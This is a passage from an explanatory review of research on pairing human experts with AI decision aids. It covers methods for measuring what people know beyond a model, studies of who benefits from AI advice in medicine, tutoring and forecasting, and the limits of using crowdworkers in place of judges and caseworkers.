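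Detecting extra knowledge doesn't guarantee a noticeable improvement overall. When Alur and colleagues applied the method to the bleeding patients, they reduced the 669 groups to 7 that small decision trees could not divide further. Doctors' decisions still helped to predict outcomes within these groups, but adding those decisions lowered the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 724 test patients.

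The groups can also show where human attention is most useful. In one plan, the hospital would ask doctors only about the group in which their judgement added most, and decide the other 86% of cases automatically. This would reduce the share of patients admitted unnecessarily, from 77.0% to 53.6% of those who didn't need hospital care. But it would admit only 97.4% of the patients who did need it, compared with 99.7% for the doctors, which is below the 99% minimum in guidelines.

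### Putting a price on unused information

Knowledge is useful for a decision only if it can change what someone should do. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) use this standard to measure knowledge in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*. Their co-authors include Hullman and Hartline, who also made the earlier criticism of experiments that leave out necessary information.

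The method compares the best payoff available with and without a piece of information. Let R(D) be the average payoff of a perfectly rational decision-maker who knows only the decisions D that a person or an AI has made, and how such decisions have related to outcomes in the past. Let R(D, V) be the payoff when that decision-maker also knows V. The value of V is then

R(D, V) − R(D)

To find out what people could add to an AI, the analyst uses the AI's predictions as D and the people's judgements as V. Swapping the two shows what the AI could add to the people's judgements.

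Guo and colleagues illustrate payoffs with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting wet, 50 for carrying the umbrella on a dry day, and none in the other two cases. Taking the umbrella is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above one third.

Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 60 of them. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day loses 50 points, and going without one on a rainy day loses 100. Someone who relies on the AI always takes the umbrella and loses 40 × 50 = 2,000 points. A neighbour looks at the sky and says that 20 of those days will stay dry, but it rains on 4 of them. Taking the umbrella on those 20 days loses 16 × 50 = 800 points, while leaving it at home loses 4 × 100 = 400. Following the neighbour's judgement therefore reduces the total loss by 400 points over the 100 days, or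 4 points a day.

If it had rained on 8 of the 20 days instead, the neighbour would still have known something, because the chance of rain on those days would have been 40% rather than 60%. The swap test would detect this with enough days. But the umbrella would still be worth taking, so the neighbour's judgement would not help with this decision.

The analyst trains one statistical model to predict outcomes from D alone and another to predict them from D and V together. The analyst then uses each model to choose the best action in past cases that neither was trained on, and compares the payoffs. If the models were tested on their training cases, V could appear to add value even if it were pure noise.

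Guo and colleagues used this method to compare five X-ray models with reports from radiologists who had not been asked to work with an AI. They used the results of two blood tests as the outcome, so the answer did not depend on other radiologists' opinions. The reports and each model contained information that the other lacked.

### Information that a pair leaves unused

A positive result on any of these tests shows that pairing could help, but the pair may not achieve that gain. Guo and colleagues examined judgements from 5,524 people who tried to spot deepfake videos. They took the combined value of the information in the videos' features and both partners' judgements as the maximum. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of that value and people's own judgements about 15%. After people had seen the AI's predictions, their decisions contained only about 30%, less than half as much as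 the predictions themselves.

This gap is possible because the method assumes perfect use of information, as does a similar measure in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the measure can predict which AI will help people more. They had 421 crowdworkers estimate house prices alone and then again with an AI. The two AI systems were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The researchers had disguised two facts about each house so that people could not interpret them. The first AI used these facts, so it had more to add to people's estimates.

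| | AI with more to add | AI with less to add |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the AI's information, as a possible reduction in error | 4.6 points | 2.0 points |
| Actual reduction in people's error, all participants | 6.2 points | 6.0 points |
| Actual reduction with explanations that highlighted what the AI could add | 6.9 points | 5.3 points |

People improved by more than the value of the information because the rows use different baselines. The baseline for the first row is the best possible use of people's original estimates, while the other rows use the estimates as people gave them, including errors that a statistical correction could remove.

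The measure ranked the two systems correctly, but the difference in their benefit was small until people received explanations designed to show what was new to them. The researchers had also deliberately made the systems different. The experiment therefore shows that the measure can work, but gives little evidence of how well it would distinguish between two systems that an organisation might buy.

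### When the judgement changes the outcome

These tests work best when the judgement is a pure prediction, like a weather forecast, but many professionals make judgements to change what happens. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) extends the swap test to such cases, using records from Georgia State University. Five advisers there worked with software that flagged students at risk of doing badly, and the advisers recorded what they did in 5,269 meetings.

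Schechtman and colleagues say that an adviser's action shows expertise if it meets three conditions. The action must help the student, the adviser must have chosen it because of something the algorithm didn't know, and it must help more because of that fact. In one real case, a student told an adviser about a medical condition that made it hard to walk far. The adviser arranged classes in nearby buildings, and the student later got good grades. The same timetable might not have helped another student.

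They prove that records of inputs, actions and outcomes can never establish all three conditions. Suppose 100 students have identical records and an adviser sends 50 of them to a tutor. Forty of the tutored students pass, compared with 30 of the others. The tutoring may have helped, or the adviser may have picked keen students who would have passed anyway, and the figures would be the same in both cases. The figures can even make helpful tutoring look harmful. If the adviser sends the students who are struggling most, they may do worse than the others despite benefiting from the tutor.

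The swap test can still rule out some actions as expert, because expert action will almost always produce a link between what advisers did and how similar students fared. Schechtman and colleagues found such a link for five of the 20 kinds of action advisers could record. They estimate that about two in three of the advisers' actions were plausibly expert. One of the five links could well be due to chance, because testing 20 kinds of action at the usual 5% standard would produce one false positive on average even if advisers knew nothing the model did not.

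The advisers' written comments are separate evidence, as they often mention money problems, career plans and personal circumstances that were not available to the algorithm. An organisation can use comments like these to learn what its staff know, which the statistical tests cannot show.

### Missing outcomes

Records often contain outcomes for only some cases. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper, and a loan officer refuses 20 who seem evasive in person. Of the 80 who get loans, 8 default. About 2 of the 20 refused applicants would have defaulted if the officer's suspicions were worthless, and perhaps 10 if the officer was a good judge of character. The bank cannot tell which, because it never lent to them.

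A common solution is to assume that refused applicants would have behaved like accepted ones with the same records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows how to evaluate algorithms precisely under an assumption of this kind, provided that every type of case has some chance of a recorded outcome. Without the assumption, the paper can only give a range of possible results, and only for some measures of error. But the assumption can't be used to test whether people know something the model does not. If the officer's decision determines which outcomes are missing, assuming that the decision is unrelated to the outcome among applicants with the same records assumes the null hypothesis.

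The bleeding study partly avoids this problem. The hospitals could see when patients they had sent home came back, and specialists, not the emergency doctors, usually decided whether admitted patients needed an urgent procedure. But a patient who went home and recovered might have had a procedure if the doctor had admitted them, so the admission decision could still have affected the outcome.

Sometimes the only way to find out is to collect new data. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) considers whether someone would have done better by following an adviser. In its simplest setting, where everyone makes the best decision they can with what they know, past results can't show this. The paper instead proposes a test that influences people's decisions, and therefore which results are available. A bank could do something similar by lending small amounts to a few randomly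 chosen applicants whom its officers would have refused.

### Outcomes that measure the wrong thing

A test can also go wrong because the recorded outcome is only a proxy, or substitute, for what people are trying to judge. For example, the hospital program described earlier used the costs of care as a proxy for patients' needs. Nurses who judge those needs correctly could fail a test based on costs.

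A proxy can also make people look more knowledgeable than they are. In their X-ray study, Alur and colleagues counted the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer. Radiologists may share habits from their training, such as treating a certain faint shadow as harmless. If such a habit is mistaken, a radiologist who follows it will agree with the majority and seem to know something that the models don't. The blood tests in Guo and colleagues' study avoid this problem, but they detect signs of heart trouble, and a radiologist's report covers much more than the heart.

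An analyst can repeat the test with several outcomes that have different weaknesses. If radiologists' judgements help predict their colleagues' opinions but not blood results, later scans or survival, the apparent knowledge may be only a habit the radiologists share.

### Judgements made with an AI's help

Past judgements are harder to interpret if people had seen an AI's advice before making them. A doctor who always follows an AI will give the same answer for two patients with identical records, because the AI does. Swapping those answers changes nothing, so the doctor will fail the test even if, working alone, they would have noticed an important difference between the patients.

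An analyst who lacks some of the data the AI used can make the opposite mistake. Schechtman and colleagues had no record of the risk predictions the advisers saw. If those predictions drew on data missing from the researchers' files, an adviser who simply followed them could appear to have private knowledge of the students.

AI advice can also change how much people find out for themselves. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) models someone who receives advice and then decides whether to gather more information. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has a disease, and can order a scan that gives the right answer 95% of the time. Because the scan takes time and effort, the doctor orders it only if it improves the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 15 percentage points. Without an AI, the doctor orders the scan and is right 95% of the time. If AI advice puts the chance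 of disease at 85%, the scan would add only 10 points, so the doctor skips it and is right 85% of the time.

The AI's advice was informative, but it made the diagnosis less reliable. The diagnosis also no longer reflected what the doctor would have learned from the scan without the advice, so a test based on the hospital's records would underestimate what its doctors can contribute. To avoid this, a hospital can ask doctors to examine some patients and record their judgement before seeing the AI's output.

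## How much expertise does the human partner need?

A test of what people know that a model doesn't is valid only for the people who took it, so an organisation also has to decide who should work with the AI. The word "expert" covers three things that affect a pairing in different ways, so deciding to use an expert doesn't settle the choice.

Task skill is how well someone does the work without help. It sets the baseline that the AI has to improve on. A skilled person will also usually be right on more of the cases the AI gets wrong than an unskilled person will, unless the skilled person and the AI fail on the same cases.

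People get private information from their role, whatever their skill. A newly qualified nurse on the ward may know that a patient has stopped eating, while an expert reading the file in another city does not.

Skill at judging the AI, meaning the ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, determines how much of their potential the pair realises. People can have this skill without being able to do the task themselves. For example, an editor who doesn't know the real quotation may still suspect that a program has invented one and send it back for checking.

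### Why novices can gain most and add nothing

When the AI is the better partner, a person's improvement has two parts:

pair − person = (AI − person) + realised gain

Part of what a person gains from working with an AI is the AI's lead over them, which is largest for the least skilled. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 cases right. A trainee who gets 55 right alone copies every answer and scores 80, a gain of 25. A specialist who gets 78 right alone overrules the AI now and then and scores 84, a gain of 6. The trainee improves more, but only the specialist beats the AI's own score, by 4 cases.

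The same effect appears across whole experiments. In the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, pairs did much better than people alone only when the AI was the stronger partner.

### Finding blocked blood vessels

For *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online game in which the public helps Alzheimer's research by watching videos of blood vessels in mouse brains and deciding whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. Participants judged 40 videos alone and later another 40 with advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. The researchers grouped participants by how well they scored without the AI. The last two columns of the table are per 100 videos, of which the AI was right on 75 and wrong on 25.

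| Group | People | Alone | With AI | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% | 58 | 9 |
| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 74% | 58 | 15 |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% | 68 | 20 |

The low performers gained the most but still did worse than the AI alone, so a laboratory that could use the AI alone would have done better without them. The high performers did much better than the AI and gained nothing from using it.

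Inkpen and colleagues conclude that the high performers could generally tell when to follow the AI, but skill at the task alone could account for the result. Someone who is right 88% of the time and ignores the AI completely would agree with about 66 of its 75 right answers and reject about 22 of its 25 wrong ones, which is close to what the high performers did.

The middle performers varied most. With the AI's advice, 20 of the 33 improved and 11 got worse. Much depended on which mistakes the AI made. Participants working alone recognised 75% of the flowing vessels but only 57% of the stalled ones. One version of the AI caught 95% of stalls but wrongly flagged 45% of flowing vessels. The eight middle performers who worked with it raised their scores from 70% to 80%, which is better than either they or the AI did alone. Two other versions were equally accurate but made different mistakes.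 Each raised middle performers' scores by only about 4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Few people who used the stall-catching version knew what kind of mistake it made. When asked afterwards, 10 of 16 thought it erred equally often on both kinds of vessel. They could still reject its false alarms because they were best at recognising flowing vessels. Users may therefore need less skill at judging an AI that is designed to compensate for their weaknesses, although eight people are too few to settle the matter.

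### Skin lesions and years of experience

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment with 302 participants from 41 countries. More than half were certified dermatologists, and most of the others were trainees or general practitioners. Participants sorted images of skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help from an image-recognition program. When the program showed a probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The program alone was right on 76.9% of a set of 600 images, so the average participant with its help did only about as well as the program alone.

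Less experienced participants tended to gain more, but the correlation between experience and gain was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in how much people benefited. A clinic that gave the program only to its junior staff would be relying on a very weak pattern.

Confidence, which Tschandl and colleagues inferred from how quickly participants answered, was more informative. Participants with more than ten years' experience gained 13.4 percentage points on the cases where they seemed unsure. They had no measurable gain where they seemed confident, because they were usually right already. Only 15 people had that much experience. The least experienced often switched to the program's answer even when they were confident.

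Raters at every level of experience did worse when the program's output was faulty. In a follow-up with 155 participants, the researchers altered some of the output so that it favoured a random wrong diagnosis. The typical participant had gained 9.5 points with the normal output but lost 6.3 points with the altered output. The researchers conclude that raters who trust a program enough to benefit from it are also vulnerable when it fails.

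People knew something that the program lacked. When the researchers merged the program's probabilities with the answers of groups of raters, accuracy reached 81.0%, compared with 73.7% for the groups alone. Combining the answers by a rule gave better results than the AI alone, but letting each person make the final choice did not, on average.

A newer skin-lesion program produced a similar result. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians scored 69% on their own and 80% with the program's help, and the program alone scored 81%. Clinicians of low, medium and high competence gained 17, 12 and 6 points.

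### Physicians given wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested who can resist an AI's mistakes. They showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who read such images less often. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the eight were deliberately wrong. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI.

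| | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on both cases with wrong advice | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Right on both cases with wrong advice | 28.3% | 17.3% |

When the advice was wrong, radiologists were right on about 50% of cases and the other doctors on about 38%. Skill at the task helped, but even the specialists got about half of these cases wrong. Radiologists also rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI, but they followed it just as often. A hospital therefore can't tell from its doctors' stated scepticism about AI whether they will follow its advice.

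The experiment had no condition without advice, so some doctors might have missed the same diagnoses unaided. Gaube and colleagues looked for traits that would identify the people who were wrong on both cases and found none, but two cases per person are too few to reveal such traits. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance of resisting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would be wrong both times and a quarter right both times, which is almost what happened.

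### Radiologists whose credentials predicted little

The most direct evidence against choosing people by credentials comes from *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024). They studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of 15 findings on chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. They measured the average distance between a radiologist's estimate and the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

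The AI helped some radiologists and harmed others. Yu and colleagues divided them by how much they benefited. The half that benefited more improved by 0.47 points, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, so these changes were modest but large enough to affect a radiologist's rank among colleagues.

The researchers then tried to predict which radiologists would benefit, using three characteristics: more than six years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging, and earlier use of AI tools. None predicted benefit reliably, alone or combined. When all three were combined, the radiologists predicted to benefit more improved by 0.07 points and the others by 0.09. These estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest difference, but they probably rule out one close to the 0.83 points that separated the two halves.

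Unaided accuracy did not reliably predict the benefit either, although chance variation in scores can make it seem to. Suppose two radiologists would each get 15 of 20 cases right on average, and an AI adds one correct answer for both. In the test without AI, one scores 13 and the other 17 by chance. With AI, they both score 16. The first seems to have gained 3 and the second to have lost 1, though the AI helped them equally. This is called regression to the mean. Yu and colleagues avoided it by measuring unaided skill on one set of cases and the benefit on another. When they used the same cases for both, they found a strong but false link between low skill and large gains.

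The blood-vessel experiment is open to this objection, because the researchers used the same scores to form the groups and to measure their gains. But participants had also judged 20 practice videos at the start, and the researchers did not use those scores to form the groups. The low, middle and high performers scored 53%, 68% and 83% on the practice videos. Measured from these scores, their gains are 14, 6 and 5 points. Most of the low performers' advantage remains, and the high performers may have gained a little after all.

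Whether the AI was right did predict how much radiologists benefited. When its estimate was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists improved by 0.7 points on average. On the few hundred readings where it was off by more than 80 points, they got worse by nearly 17 points.

Unaided skill is a good guide for a hospital that wants the most accurate readings with AI, because the radiologists who were better without the AI were still better with it. But neither seniority nor unaided skill predicts whose work the AI will improve. Everyone in the study was a radiologist, so the results don't imply that someone without the training would do as well. The results also don't show how much private information helps, because the analysis pooled readings made with and without the patient's clinical history.

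Results from other medical studies are mixed. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) counts nine studies in which experts and non-experts improved by similar amounts, six in which non-experts improved more and two in which experts improved more. Who gains more probably depends on the specialty and on how much the experts can still improve. A meta-analysis of 12 studies, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (2024), found the smallest gains among dermatologists and the largest among other clinicians.

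### Professionals working with language models

Three recent studies tested professionals alone, a language model alone and the two together.

In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 42 orthopaedic doctors written descriptions of 40 rare diseases. The doctors diagnosed each one, saw the suggestions of a language model that had diagnosed 36 of the 40 correctly, and then diagnosed each one again the same day.

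*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology, 20 of whom had finished their training at least ten years earlier. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of a system built on Llama 4, with supporting passages it cited from medical sources.

In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 advised them, and the researchers chose the cases so that its advice was right in 80% of them.

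| | Alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic doctors, intermediate | 42.2% | 90.0% | 68.8% |
| Orthopaedic doctors, senior | 58.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Physicians in dermatology | 70.8% | 87.5% | 82.6% |
| Trained tutors | 69.6% | 80.0% | 70.3% |
| Crowdworkers judging tutors | 71.4% | 80.0% | 74.2% |

The 87.5% figure follows from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report. The tutoring figures are for advice without an explanation. No group did as well as the AI alone.

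The two groups of orthopaedic doctors gained about the same number of points, and the difference between their gains was not statistically significant. But the senior doctors started closer to the AI's score, so they closed 79% of the gap, compared with 56% for the intermediate doctors.

The tutors' results show that a credential can be a poor guide to performance. Their training gave them no advantage at this task when they worked alone. With the AI, their scepticism prevented some errors but caused more. When the AI was wrong, the tutors were wrong in 66% of cases and the crowdworkers in 76%. But the AI was right four times as often as it was wrong, and the reported averages imply that when its advice was correct, the tutors were right in about 79% of cases and the crowdworkers in about 87%.

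Professionals were still right in some cases where the models were wrong. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that the physicians' own first answers had been right in 48 of those. If the physicians had kept those 48 answers and otherwise accepted the AI's, they would have finished 6.5 percentage points above the AI. They instead finished 4.9 points below it, mainly because they rejected the AI's answer in 61 of the 171 cases where it was right and their first answer was wrong.

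The physicians' ability to spot the AI's errors also depended on what it showed them. They kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's wrong answer in the cited passages, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a passage supported it. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the quality of the citations at random, but the results suggest that skill at judging an AI may not carry over from one display to another.

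Experts have added accuracy under more favourable conditions. In the epilepsy study described earlier, fully trained neurologists working with the AI scored about 8 points higher than the AI alone, and residents scored about 7 points higher. Both groups had started at nearly the same level as the AI, unlike anyone in the table above.

Several other studies compare juniors who have AI help with seniors who don't. In *Bridging the experience gap* (2026), junior anaesthetists' accuracy scores rose from 61.7 to 86.0 out of 100 with a language model, while unaided seniors scored 91.7. *Impact of Large Language Model Assistance on Radiologists’ Diagnostic Performance* (2026) reports that trainees with AI help included the right brain tumour among their top three diagnoses 81.1% of the time, about as often as unaided certified radiologists (80.7%). These results may be useful to a hospital short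 of specialists, but they don't show that the juniors contributed anything to the AI's answers, or that seniors with AI would do no better. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that juniors with AI did worse than seniors with AI after adjusting for the type of scan.

### Skill at working with an AI

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) tried to measure the ability to work with an AI separately from the ability to do the task, using data from 667 people who solved problems alone and with a language model. They found that the two abilities were distinct. People who were better at inferring what others think and know did better with the AI but no better alone, possibly because they noticed what the model would need to be told.

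*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study in which people predicted events with an AI's help. Most either deferred to the model or used it to confirm their first guess, which made them less accurate than the model alone. A minority matched or beat a betting market's forecasts. Perspective-taking, intellectual humility and curiosity set this minority apart, while raw cognitive ability did not. Ming describes these findings as preliminary.

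Experience in a field may still shape how people use an AI. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often copied its output and checked it only superficially. The careful approach preserved people's understanding but tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

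### Testing the people who will do the work

Since credentials predict so little, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring how each radiologist responds to the AI, in realistic conditions and on cases representative of the hospital's patients. The same advice applies to other work. During the test, candidates should have the private information the job would give them, so a nurse who will see patients on the ward should see them in the test too.

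The test has to include cases that the AI gets right and cases that it gets wrong. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an organisation is choosing between two people:

| | AI's 10 errors corrected | AI's 90 right answers spoiled | Pair's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior specialist | 6 | 9 | 87 |
| Junior colleague | 3 | 2 | 91 |

The specialist catches twice as many errors but makes the result worse than the AI alone. Someone who tested candidates only on the AI's mistakes would choose the specialist, which would be the wrong choice unless those mistakes were so serious that catching them mattered more than the overall score.

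An ordinary sample of cases may contain too few AI errors to show how well a candidate catches them. If a candidate corrects 5 of 10 errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%. If they correct 20 of 40, the range narrows to 35% to 65%. To test candidates on more errors, an organisation can add past cases that the AI got wrong, then weight the results by how often such errors occur in practice. It shouldn't add so many that candidates learn to distrust the AI more than they would at work.

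Each candidate should also judge some cases alone and others with the AI. If the organisation picks the people with the best scores, it should test them again on new cases, because some of them will have scored well by luck. It can use job titles to decide whom to test, but should choose who works with the AI based on the results.

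## What goes wrong when crowdworkers stand in for experts?

Judges, doctors and social workers are hard to recruit for studies and have little time, so many researchers test crowdworkers instead. Crowdworkers do short paid tasks through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, usually without training in the field being studied. Results from crowdworkers can mislead an organisation that wants to know how well its own professionals will do with an AI.

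### What untrained participants can't show

Rastogi and colleagues argue that a person must have some strength that the model lacks for the pairing to help. On a task that demands expertise, that strength comes from training, experience and information available on the job. Crowdworkers have none of these, so there is no reason to expect them to complement the model. If they fail to improve on it, the choice of participants may be the reason, and we can conclude little about experts from the result. Rastogi and colleagues object on similar grounds to experiments that give people only the information the model has, because then even experts have no private information to contribute.

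The argument is about what to expect, and doesn't prove that untrained people never add anything. But counting the cases they get right can make them look more useful than they are. Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases and a participant guesses. The guesser will be right on about 10 of the AI's 20 errors, so the pairing seems able to raise accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. But the guesser will also contradict the AI on about 40 cases where it is right, and has no way to tell which disagreements are the AI's errors.

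Using crowdworkers can lead to two opposite errors. In the earlier example, the trainee gained 25 points by copying the AI, while the specialist gained only 6 but beat the AI's own score. A researcher who tested only people like the trainee would overstate how much the AI helps specialists and miss the complementarity they achieve. A hospital that relied on the study might buy the system expecting too large an improvement, or let the system work alone when specialists could have improved its results.

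### Predicting who will be rearrested

Much of the debate about crowdworkers concerns US criminal courts, where judges often see a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018) reports that COMPAS, one tool that produces these estimates, had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998.

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with 400 people from Mechanical Turk. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether each would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also found that age and the number of prior convictions were enough to match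 the accuracy of COMPAS, which uses more than a hundred facts.

This is useful evidence about the software, since a court could get similar accuracy from a much simpler formula. It is much weaker evidence about judges. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, whereas judges may never find out what happened to the people they released. The descriptions also contained nothing but a few facts that predict reoffending well.

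Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, tested how much these conditions mattered. They recruited 645 people from the same platform, who each judged 50 defendants. The researchers chose at random who would receive feedback, and used four sets of cases with different rates of reoffending. Two of the sets used COMPAS:

| Outcome to predict | Share rearrested | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS |
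|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any crime | 48% | 62% | 64% | 65% |
| Violent crime | 11% | 60% | 83% | 89% |

The figures with feedback cover each person's last 10 answers, by which time they had had a chance to learn. Lin and colleagues reproduced the original result when people predicted rearrest for any crime. For violent crime, people without feedback did far worse than COMPAS because they predicted too many arrests, even though the researchers had repeatedly told them how rare such arrests were. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime would have scored 89%.

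In the other two sets, some participants also read about ten further risk factors, such as employment and drug use. Statistical models ranked offenders more accurately with this information, but people barely improved. In one set, the half of the offenders whom participants considered riskiest included 58% of those who later went back to prison. A random half would have included 50%, and the half that an established risk tool picked included 74%.

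Neither team paired people with an algorithm, but their results show how easily a researcher can change the human baseline that a pairing has to beat. If people with a tool's help scored 85% at predicting violent crime, the tool would seem to add 25 points compared with people who had no feedback, but only 2 compared with people who did. Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, found that the effects of a task's design also varied with crowdworkers' characteristics, including how readily they question their first intuition.

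Lin and colleagues think algorithms would probably beat people in real courts, where feedback is rare and information plentiful. They also cite earlier studies in which risk tools outperformed judges and correctional officers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, adds that participants in crowdworker experiments have an advantage over judges, who must work through police reports, victim statements and clinical assessments of varying relevance. But a judge may also learn something important from that material that was missing from the descriptions participants read. An experiment without judges, or without the material they see, can't show whether the extra information helps them more than it hinders them.

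### What a judge is trying to do

*Crowdworkers Are Not Judges* (Lurie and Mulligan, 2020) is a critique, with no new experiment, of studies in which crowdworkers, usually from Mechanical Turk, read a few sentences about a criminal case, see a risk score and say what should happen. These studies include two 2019 papers by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. Such experiments can show how members of the public react to a risk score, but applying the results to judges means assuming that legal training, professional duties and court routines make little difference.

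Lurie and Mulligan give reasons to doubt this. Professionals tend to take less advice than other people, especially from machines. Judges also pursue aims that the scores leave out. In one study they cite, judges were consistently lenient towards defendants aged 23 and under, although youth strongly predicts rearrest. An experimenter who scored only predictive accuracy would count that leniency as a mistake, though a judge might consider it just.

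Recruiting judges for the same experiment would not solve every problem. Lurie and Mulligan describe research in which judges who read short case histories considered the defendant's criminal record. In court, the same judges almost always followed the bail recommendation of the district attorney, whom the written cases had left out.

Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, used crowdworkers to examine the method itself. As Berger and colleagues describe the experiment, 531 laypeople from Mechanical Turk read profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania and learned the true outcome for the first 14. For the rest, some participants immediately saw the prediction of a model trained on the state's records, while others made their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the model's.

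Seeing the prediction first did not move participants' answers closer to it. They spent less than 10 seconds on most cases, and often predicted that someone would be rearrested even when they put the chance well below 50%. Perhaps they thought that missing a future offender was worse than raising a false alarm, or paid little attention to the difference between the two questions. A researcher who looked only at the yes-or-no answers would miss both possibilities. The rearrest data in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed come from these answers, so the earlier figures on how often people accept correct advice partly describe crowdworkers making quick decisions.

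Fogliato and colleagues also compared participants' predictions with judges' decisions, which depended partly on factors unrelated to the risk of rearrest. So even a crowdworker who predicted rearrest perfectly would be a poor model of a judge.

Crowdworkers may judge risk more harshly than a tool does, while judges may be more lenient than the tool. Lin and colleagues' crowdworkers overestimated risk in three of the four sets of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examined pretrial decisions and found that when a tool's recommendation differed from the judge's decision, the recommendation tended to be harsher. Predictions and bail decisions are not directly comparable, but a county that relied on the crowdworker results might expect a risk tool to make its judges more lenient when it could make them harsher.

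Results from laypeople sometimes do match what happens in court. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite evidence that people who see a machine's predictions can use them in ways that widen racial disparities. They also describe Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky, where the racial gap in incarceration grew after judges began to receive risk scores. One reason, which only data on judges could establish, was that judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants.

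Judges can also ignore a tool, which is hardly possible for a participant whose task is to read a score. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) uses interviews with 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania to document resistance to the state's sentencing risk tool. The interviewees were probably more familiar with such tools than most judges, because judges who knew the tools were more likely to agree to talk.

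But judges' expertise does not always improve their decisions. *Man and machine* describes a model that researchers trained to imitate judges' release decisions, and it did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The model kept the judges' usual response to the recorded facts and dropped whatever else influenced them from case to case. Those other influences made the judges' decisions worse overall on this measure of crime, which mainly counted failures to appear in court.

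### Screeners who noticed faulty scores

Child-protection workers show what professionals can add when they have information the model lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a program calculates from county records about the family. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

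For more than a year, a technical fault made the program misread some records and display wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the displayed scores with corrected ones for 11,802 reports. Among children with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the investigated children in the first group, but only 15% in the second.

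Workers also resisted some scores that were too high, though less consistently. They investigated 66% of all the cases the program marked for default investigation, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for this success. The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves, so they still had access to the correct information. They had also learned the job before the program existed, and knew how to interpret those records. A crowdworker who saw only the score and a summary based on the same faulty data could not have noticed the mistake. The study shows that workers could make up for information the program had lost, but not that they would have improved on a program that worked properly.

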